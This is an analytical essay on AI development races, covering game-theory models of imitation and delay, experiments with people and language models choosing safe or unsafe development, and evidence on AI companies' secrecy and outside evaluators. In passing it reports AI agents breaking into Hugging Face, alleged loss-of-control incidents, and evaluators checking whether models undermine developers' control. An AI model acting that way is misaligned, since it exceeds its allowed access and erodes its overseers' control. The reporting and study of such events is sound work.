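Two safe developers that choose best responses stay safe, since switching to unsafe development would lower a developer's payoff from 0.50 to 0.45. Suppose one of them switches by mistake. Its payoff falls to 0.45, but its rival's falls to zero. If the developers copy whoever is doing better, the safe one imitates the unsafe one, and both end up with 0.225. The unsafe developer has no reason to switch back, because it never sees anyone doing better.

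If every developer races every other, a single unsafe developer earns more than the safe ones in any group of ten or fewer. In a group of twelve or more, the safe developers race one another often enough to earn more than the unsafe one. The number of companies at the frontier of AI is well within the range where copying spreads one developer's mistaken choice to be unsafe.

Even a large population of developers can end up unsafe. If half of the developers are safe at the start, the safe ones receive an average payoff of 0.25 and the unsafe ones 0.34. In an evenly split population, safe development has a higher payoff than unsafe development only if the risk of losing everything exceeds 78 per cent, although everyone would be better off if all developers were safe once that risk exceeds 33 per cent.

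*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of this work, describes companies and nations as one population whose mix of strategies changes over time. The results are usually the long-run frequencies of the strategies, so these models depend on a process of adjustment. But developers that adjust by copying others learn only about strategies already in use, and they don't consider whether a strategy that worked for one company would work for another with fewer chips.

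Some versions include conditional developers, which start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* reports that adding them does not make outcomes safer, presumably because one slow round is enough to lose the race. Conditional strategies do better in the model that accompanies *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where each unsafe choice adds to the winner's risk of a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs that model and reports that the most common strategy is to be unsafe in every round when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent, it is to start safe and then copy.

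A conditional developer's view of its opponent is one round old, and this seems to be the only late information in these AI models. None of them has developers copy strategies on the basis of old payoffs. General work on imitation does. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* discusses players who copy whatever paid better τ units of time ago, and reports a limit that Tao and Wang found in 1997. A stable mixture of two strategies survives only if

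τ < π(d₁ + d₂) / (2·d₁·d₂)

Here π is the circle constant, d₁ is the gain from switching strategies when everyone else uses the first strategy, and d₂ is the gain when everyone else uses the second. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* expresses the same limit in terms of the game's payoffs.

In the earlier example with room for only one leader, a developer gains 0.4 by holding when the others leap and 0.3 by leaping when they hold. If the odds of leaping grow by 1 per cent per period for every 0.01 advantage in payoff from leaping, the limit on the delay is about nine periods. With older information, the share of developers that leap keeps swinging around 3/7. The speed of response times the delay equals π/2 at the limit, as in the delayed arms race, because here too the population responds to its own past state.

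*Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) notes that a delay doesn't change the equilibrium mixture of strategies in these basic models. The safe-or-unsafe example has no stable mixture, because each choice has a higher payoff the more common it is. A delay would mainly slow the shift toward everyone choosing safe or everyone choosing unsafe. Copying could produce lasting swings in an AI race only if cutting corners had the highest payoff when few others were doing it.

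## Experiments with people and language models

Decision-makers might copy successful rivals, calculate best responses, or do some of both. In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) tested how people adjust in a market with four firms. Theocharis had predicted that full best responses would produce ever wider swings in such a market, but the swings did not appear in the experiment.

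### Four firms that settled anyway

The price in this market was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. The reaction slope was −1/2, as in the earlier example market, so B was −3/2. At equilibrium, each firm would produce 19.8 units. If all four firms repeatedly switched to their best responses at the same time, each firm's output would end up alternating between 0 and 49.5 units.

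The researchers recruited 48 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, many of whom had never studied economics. Each group of four played for 40 periods. After every period, participants saw the other three firms' total output, the price and their own profit. An on-screen calculator made it very easy to find the best response to any output by the others, and participants used it in about two periods out of three.

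In six groups, participants could change their output every period. In the other six, each participant had a one-in-three chance each period of having to repeat their previous output. In theory, this should let output settle even when firms adjust all the way to their best responses, because they no longer always move at the same time.

Both kinds of market came close to equilibrium. Over the last 20 periods, total output averaged 84.0 with free adjustment and 82.6 with inertia, compared with 79.2 at equilibrium. Output also varied less in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Six groups of each kind are too few to detect a modest difference between the two kinds of market, but swings between 0 and 198 would have been obvious.

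The markets settled because people rarely moved all the way to their best response. With free adjustment, they moved exactly to it in about 5 per cent of cases. In 52 per cent, they stayed put or covered less than four-fifths of the distance, and in 22 per cent they moved the wrong way. A mixture of best response and imitation fitted their behaviour best. In each period, participants changed their output by about 43 per cent of its distance from the best response, plus about 32 per cent of its distance from the other firms' average. Adding fictitious play, in which people respond to everything their rivals have done so far, barely improved the fit.

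An adjustment share of 0.43 is well below the limit of 0.8 for four firms. Imitating the average doesn't affect the total, because the firms' moves towards one another cancel out. By this rule, each period multiplies the total error by 1 − 0.43 × 5/2, or about −0.07, so one step removes almost all of it. The correlation between one period's total output and the next was −0.04, close to this prediction.

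Imitation would matter more if information were older. If participants saw only figures that were k periods further out of date and otherwise behaved the same way, the total error would follow

e(t + 1) = 0.26 · e(t) − 0.33 · e(t − k)

The two numbers add up to less than 1 in absolute value, so the market would settle at any lag. Without the imitation, an adjustment share of 0.43 would be at the stability limit for k = 3. This is only an extrapolation, because Huck and colleagues did not vary the age of the information, and people might react differently to figures they knew were old. Their inertia treatment delayed participants' actions but left their information current. A direct test would need only the same market with older figures on the screen.

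Participants also lost little by moving only part of the way to their best response. A firm that missed it by 10 units lost 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth about 11 US cents. A company with billions at stake and staff to do the calculations might move closer to its best response, which would make a market like this less stable.

### Where caution does not help

Huck and colleagues contrast their result with a two-firm experiment that Cox and Walker published in 1998. Play converged to the equilibrium in one market, where best responses should lead to it, but almost never came near the equilibrium in the other, where best responses should lead away from it.

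Huck and colleagues do not explain this difference, but the theorems on partial adjustment may. In Cox and Walker's unstable market, the product of the two firms' reaction slopes is above 1, so smaller steps only slow the firms as they move apart. In the four-firm market, smaller steps stop the swings. Human caution therefore seems to prevent instability only in markets of the second kind.

In another experiment, by Rassenti and colleagues (2000), five firms had very different costs. Their total output converged, but their individual outputs did not. An industry's total output can therefore look stable while each company's share of it is still changing.

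More information about rivals can also intensify competition when people can see who is winning but can't work out what they should do. In several experiments, participants who saw each rival's output and profit, but did not know how output determined profit, tended to copy the most profitable firm. All firms sell at the same price, so the largest producer earns the most as long as the price is above cost, and copying it raises output until profits disappear. In the four-firm market above, each firm would then produce 24.75 units instead of 19.8. An AI company that sees a rival's revenue, but can only guess how much it would earn from the same strategy, may be in a similar position.

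### A race between safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, studies a situation closer to AI development. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, with each person representing a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development added 1 to a company's progress and unsafe development added 1.5. The payoffs for one round, in units worth 2 pence, were as follows.

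| Participant's choice | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ended with probability 0.2, so the average length was nine rounds. The participant with more progress then won 100 units, or £2, and tied participants split the prize. Winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

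Both participants chose at the same time. After each round, each saw the other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Their information was as current as simultaneous choices allow (k = 0), so neither could build up a lead in secret.

Suppose that each participant always makes the same choice. With nine rounds on average and a maximum risk of p, the expected payoffs are:

| Participant's strategy | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
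|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Two safe participants have no reason to switch if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which means p is at least about 0.515. Two unsafe participants have no reason to switch if 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means p is at most about 0.921. Below the first cutoff, the only equilibrium is for both participants to be unsafe, and above the second, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is an equilibrium, but the participants do better if both are safe. The 60 and 90 per cent treatments are in this middle range.

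These cutoffs do not apply to participants who can vary their choices. A participant who chooses unsafe in the first round and safe after that beats an always-safe opponent by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this strategy has a 10 per cent probability of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 instead of 59. An always-safe strategy is therefore easy to exploit at every risk level in the experiment.

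### What people responded to

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan to compare the 60 and 90 per cent treatments. They found no difference, as participants in both chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. After seeing how people behaved in these treatments, the researchers added a 10 per cent treatment, in which the rate was 64 per cent. The increase is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in an analysis that accounts for the pairing. The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment but only 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment.

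The researchers also measured people's general willingness to take risks, using a choice between gambles. They had expected it to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. After these two null results, they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest pattern was a response to the opponent. For a participant who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. But this may partly reflect that some pairs were more aggressive than others throughout. The pre-registered model, which allows for such differences between pairs, puts the ratio at about 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. (The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect.)

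Taken at face value, the estimates from both models imply that an unsafe choice by the opponent raises the probability of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 7 to 25 percentage points, a reaction slope of about 0.07 to 0.25. The choices would then be strategic complements. But the slope is far below 1, the value at which a race between two developers escalates, so a burst of unsafe play would tend to fade.

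The study's evidence that falling behind leads people to choose unsafe is weaker than its title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048 when the analysis included each participant's first-round choice and 0.113 when it did not. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. An analysis that did not separate these situations found no clear effect of position. The researchers had not planned to test the effect of falling behind, and the result depends on which variables they include, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

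A participant's position also depends partly on their earlier choices, because unsafe development moves them ahead. People who tend to choose unsafe development are therefore more likely to be in front, which could hide a real effect of falling behind.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, puts language models into the same game and compares them with the human participants. The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 records of play for each. Each model played against copies of itself. Before each decision, it received a description of the state of the race, including the previous round's choices. The software kept each choice hidden until every player had chosen.

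Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54 per cent for its GPT-5.4-nano. It was 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and ranged from 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, with people's choices counted from the second round. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

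| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk, almost always choosing the unsafe option when risk was low and almost never when it was high. The evolutionary model of the race predicts a similar drop, from 98 per cent unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60 per cent to 2 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but people showed no similar drop.

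GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but followed a different policy. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the next choice, the opponent's last choice accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap in progress. Claude Sonnet 5 looked closest to people, at 51 per cent. Such figures can mislead when a model plays itself, because two copies of Claude Opus 5 facing the same risk make the same choice, so each seems to respond to the other even if both respond only to the risk.

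People also varied much more among themselves. The researchers used a clustering program to group records with similar choices and positions over the first five rounds. It found eleven groups and left 13 per cent of the records outside them. People appeared in all eleven groups, whereas every record of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If rival companies left their strategic decisions to copies of one model, they would be more likely to move in step, which in Cournot's market turns overreaction into lasting swings.

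Instructions that described a company's executive as willing to take risks, rather than as very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A rate measured without such a description is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave as a company's agent.

A model can also produce plausible choices without following the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. The larger models may do much better, but the researchers do not report this test for them.

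### Three to five companies

The number of competitors matters a great deal in the theorems, but there is little evidence from language models about its effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports 180 races, with 6,120 decisions in total, for two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies increased.

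Adding companies also changes the payoffs. In each round, the companies share a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed, and safe development costs each company that chooses it 1 unit. If every company chooses safe development, each earns 1 unit with two companies, a third of a unit with three, nothing with four and −0.2 units with five. A model that chose unsafe development more often in a larger group might be reacting to the lower return on safe development rather than to the number of rivals.

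In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last, which is consistent with the idea that falling behind encourages risk. The order reversed when the model was given a description of a risk-tolerant executive, with unsafe play at 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for those in last place. The reversal may again arise because unsafe choices help put companies ahead, so when unsafe play is more frequent, more of the leaders are companies that play unsafely.

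### From participants to companies

A choice between two options can show which way people react but not the adjustment share, because someone who wants to go slightly faster has to switch completely from safe to unsafe. Participants in the AI-race experiments also could not pause, since even safe development added a full step of progress in every round. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether rivals would join a pause.

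The risk in these races was also private. A setback cost the winner its earnings and left its opponent unharmed, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a disaster ends both firms' profits. Participants had no reason to slow down to make the race safer for both sides, and falling behind protected them from a setback. If an opponent's recklessness could cost them their earnings, they might behave more cautiously, or they might decide that their own caution was pointless.

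The small stakes in these experiments make it hard to infer how strongly companies would react. A participant who gambled on unsafe development risked a few pounds, while a company may risk its survival by causing an accident or by losing the race. Higher stakes could therefore strengthen both caution and competitive pressure, and experiments with a £2 prize cannot show which effect would be larger.

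Students and online workers also decide alone and quickly, whereas a company has committees, budgets and specialists. That could make companies' choices more consistent than those of the participants, whose next move was only slightly easier to predict than a coin toss. But in the Berlin experiment, people seldom moved all the way to their best response, even though they knew the payoffs, had current information and could press a button that showed them that response. Anyone who predicts that AI companies will overreact to each other therefore needs separate evidence that companies adjust more fully than these people did.

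## What AI developers can be observed to do

To judge whether AI companies overreact to one another, an observer would need to know what each company believed about its rivals and what it changed as a result. Evaluators have published dates from inside one company, so outsiders can now estimate how old some of those beliefs must have been, but it is much harder to tell why a company acted.

### How long a system stays hidden

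AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack skills. It was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

Developers have kept other systems internal for longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that assessment, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives the month each finished training. The gaps below are based on those dates.

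| Anthropic system | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Internal use | Announcement | At least 6 weeks |
| Model 2 | End of training, July | METR's report, 5 November | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Model 3 | End of training, August or September | METR's report | 5 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | End of training, September or October | METR's report | 1 to 9 weeks |

The last three models were still unreleased when METR published, so their deployment lags are longer than the gaps in the table. The information lag is shorter than the deployment lag here, because rivals could read about Model 4 in METR's report within about nine weeks of the end of its training.

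Four models from one company are a small and probably biased sample. A company that keeps a programme completely secret contributes no dates. In one of the earlier examples based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing could survive gaps of up to ten months. The observed gaps are shorter than that, but the ten-month limit depends on a hazard that nobody has measured.

The same delay in information also hides more progress when development is faster. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, four months of secrecy hide as much progress as 7.6 months did earlier. A rival that updated its old information by assuming the earlier pace would miss almost half of that progress.

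The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) gives METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3. A four-month delay would then hide between 5.2 and 12 months of progress at the old pace. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

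Rivals had some warning, because Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So even specialists who followed the public models closely were relying on outdated estimates of the speed-up.

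Leaks would not necessarily have helped rivals. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A rival that heard the figure from an engineer would have badly misjudged Anthropic's pace, even though the information was current.

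If AI also helps developers change course faster, the same lag becomes more dangerous in markets where they overreact. In the earlier example, four developers could cope with information up to about a year old. If they adjusted twice as fast, that limit would fall to about six months. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and a developer that has to wait for chips and buildings may adjust no faster than before.

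### A gap in capability is not a lag in information

People often describe one AI company as several months behind another. This gap is the time the follower takes to match the leader's capability, not the age of its information about the leader. A company a year behind can be fully informed if the leader publishes everything, and two equally advanced companies can both be relying on old figures about each other.

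Release dates can be misleading about which company reached a capability level first. Suppose company A releases a system one month after building it, and company B releases an equally capable system three months after A's release. B appears to be three months behind, but if it kept its system internal for five months before releasing it, it reached that level a month before A.

Better information and better technology can have separate effects on a race. A report on an unreleased model may reduce a rival's information lag from four months to one without narrowing its capability gap. If the rival then copies the leader's methods, the capability gap shrinks too, but an observer should not count that as a strategic reaction.

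The age of the information also varies between reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4.

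METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one from February to March and another from August to October. If such rounds came every six months and each report described models as they were 16 weeks before publication, a rival relying on the reports would have information 16 weeks old on the day of publication and 42 weeks old just before the next report. An average lag would hide this increase.

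### Promises that match and actions that differ

The exchange between two developers with the best-documented timing concerns outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise the same day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's.

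Both developers had also faced a common shock over the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links both developers' promises to the alarm that followed. That alarm could explain why both wanted outside evaluators, but it can hardly explain why they promised nearly the same thing on the same day. The similarity and timing of the promises are good evidence that a developer can respond to a rival's announcement within hours.

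The companies took longer to act, and their reasons are harder to determine. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the promise. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after the promise. In between, both had signed the White House accord, which called for outside audits.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced its hand, but the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments "also support" OpenAI's commitments under the accord. At about the same time, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. OpenAI might have introduced evaluators because of Anthropic, the government or its own accidents, and a single announcement isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

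OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise almost at once but took longer to act and, according to several critics, did much less than it had promised. The estimated adjustment share would be close to 1 if based only on the promises, but much lower if based on the access OpenAI granted.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. The companies' support is also weak evidence, because a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown until somebody asks it to slow down.

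Anthropic finished training another model in September or October. The training may have begun before Amodei's essay, and METR's growth estimate mostly covers the months before it, so neither proves that he did not mean what he wrote. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, a company that prefers a joint slowdown but expects its rivals to race would also behave exactly like one with no interest in pacing. Its behaviour after a verified slowdown by its rivals would be much better evidence of what it prefers.

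Companies can also act alike without responding to each other. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Each had its own secrets to protect, so each could have sought this control regardless of what the other did.

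A company that slows down after a rival's system accidentally causes harm may have learned that its own systems are more dangerous than it thought. In the models, this changes its estimate of the hazard, and it could slow down for that reason alone, regardless of the rival's capability level. An observer who saw both companies slow down might wrongly conclude that their capability levels were strategic complements.

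### What Anthropic fears its rivals would learn

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company's stated reason, quoted by METR, was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

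This shows that Anthropic expects its rivals to use information about its methods, but it provides little evidence of how they would react to Anthropic's capability level alone. The two reactions are easy to confuse, because a developer that learns a better method may advance even if it would otherwise hold back when a rival advances.

In the two-developer example market, a developer's best response to a rival with capability y is 1 − y/2. Suppose the rival publishes a method that lowers the developer's costs by 0.2 per unit of capability, raising the developer's best response to 1.1 − y/2. If the rival's capability has also risen by 0.1, the developer's best response rises by 0.05 overall. An observer comparing these two changes would calculate a slope of +1/2, although the true slope is still −1/2.

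Anthropic's choice of redactions is not enough to establish whether rivals would also speed up if they learned how advanced the company is. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and the figure for Anthropic's pace was public. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress even if rivals reacted to it.

### Why release dates do not reveal a reaction slope

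Two companies will often release new systems within days of each other by chance, though observers tend to assume that one was responding to the other. If two companies each release six major systems a year on random days, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one release from each will fall within two days of the other. With five such companies, there would be about five such pairs of releases a year on average.

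A company that releases a system two days after a rival's release cannot have built it in response. At most, it brought the release forward. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview internal for at least six weeks, so it could have released the model earlier in response to a rival. Release dates may therefore give some evidence of how developers adjust deployment in response to rivals, but they can miss a decision to train a larger system that will appear a year later.

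Better data on capability levels would still leave the problem of common shocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be two developers' distances from their usual trends, and suppose that

x₁ = b·x₂ + u + e₁ and x₂ = b·x₁ + u + e₂

Here u is a shock that affects both developers, such as a new generation of chips, and e₁ and e₂ are independent shocks of equal size that affect only one. An observer who doesn't know u can calculate how much higher one developer's level tends to be when the other's is one unit higher. If s is the variance of the common shock divided by the variance of each separate shock, this observed slope is

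[(1 + 2s)(1 + b)² − (1 − b)²] / [(1 + 2s)(1 + b)² + (1 − b)²]

Very different values of b can produce the same result.

| True reaction slope (b) | Relative variance of common shocks (s) | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 13 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, each developer wants to hold back when the other advances, but common shocks move both in the same direction so strongly that they appear to be racing each other. In the third row, neither reacts to the other. More years of the same data would give a more precise estimate of the observed slope but would not show which row is true.

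The order of events also doesn't reliably show whether one company is responding to another. If a new chip reaches one company in March and another in June, the second may seem to follow the first when both are reacting to the chip. If a company hears that a rival is about to release a system and hurries its own out first, its response comes before the rival's release.

A more convincing estimate needs an event that changes one developer's capability and affects its rivals only through that change. A fire at a data centre might qualify. If the fire lowers one developer's capability by 0.2 and its only rival ends up 0.05 higher than it would have been otherwise, the reaction slope is −0.25. The observer has to wait until the rival has heard the news and finished adjusting, because a measurement taken after only half of the adjustment would give −0.125.

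The attack on Hugging Face would be a poor event for this purpose, because it changed both OpenAI's position and everyone's view of the danger. A defect in one company's chips would be better, if its rivals used different chips.

METR's report of 5 November gave Anthropic's rivals new information about its unreleased models without changing the models. A researcher with access to the rivals' plans could compare the computing power they assigned to training before and after that date. But OpenAI's plans might have changed that month because of the California lawsuit, so the researcher would want to look at several companies and several reports.

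### What evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators working inside AI companies can now see some of the data needed for such a study. According to CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

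Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also designed a middle level of access, at which evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

METR's November findings on the speed of Anthropic's research did not come from these arrangements. McCandlish said the work behind the findings had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it. METR examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later.

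The new evaluators will not necessarily shorten the information lag between rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information on computing power and training as examples of what the company cannot share publicly. The company wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. The withheld information would be the most useful to rivals for estimating Anthropic's capability, so they still depend on what the evaluators can publish.

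OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first evaluators. They receive access to some internal models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on their tasks. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

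Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

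These rules protect secrets but can also delay bad news. If an employee mentions a problem in the first week, Apollo might have to find its own evidence or wait for OpenAI's confirmation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

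In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet that promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to involve the evaluators more deeply.

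For rivals trying to judge each other's pace, what evaluators assess may matter more than the dispute over access. METR's proposal for assessing developers has separate guides on alignment, control, and how much AI is accelerating research. OpenAI has agreed with METR on an assessment of alignment in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and provisionally on another test of its monitoring. None of the tasks OpenAI announced for the four evaluators is to measure how fast its research is accelerating.

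OpenAI can read an independent estimate of Anthropic's pace, while Anthropic has no comparable estimate of OpenAI's. If the two tried to coordinate the pace of their development, OpenAI could more easily speed up unnoticed. Anthropic might therefore reasonably hesitate to slow down, even if its leaders believed that OpenAI would probably keep its word.

METR's experience suggests that an evaluator could report on pace without exposing many technical secrets, since METR could report its main conclusions even though it could not report most of the best evidence. Rivals would have to take such conclusions largely on trust. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The White House accord also does not set an agreed pace that evaluators could check companies against.
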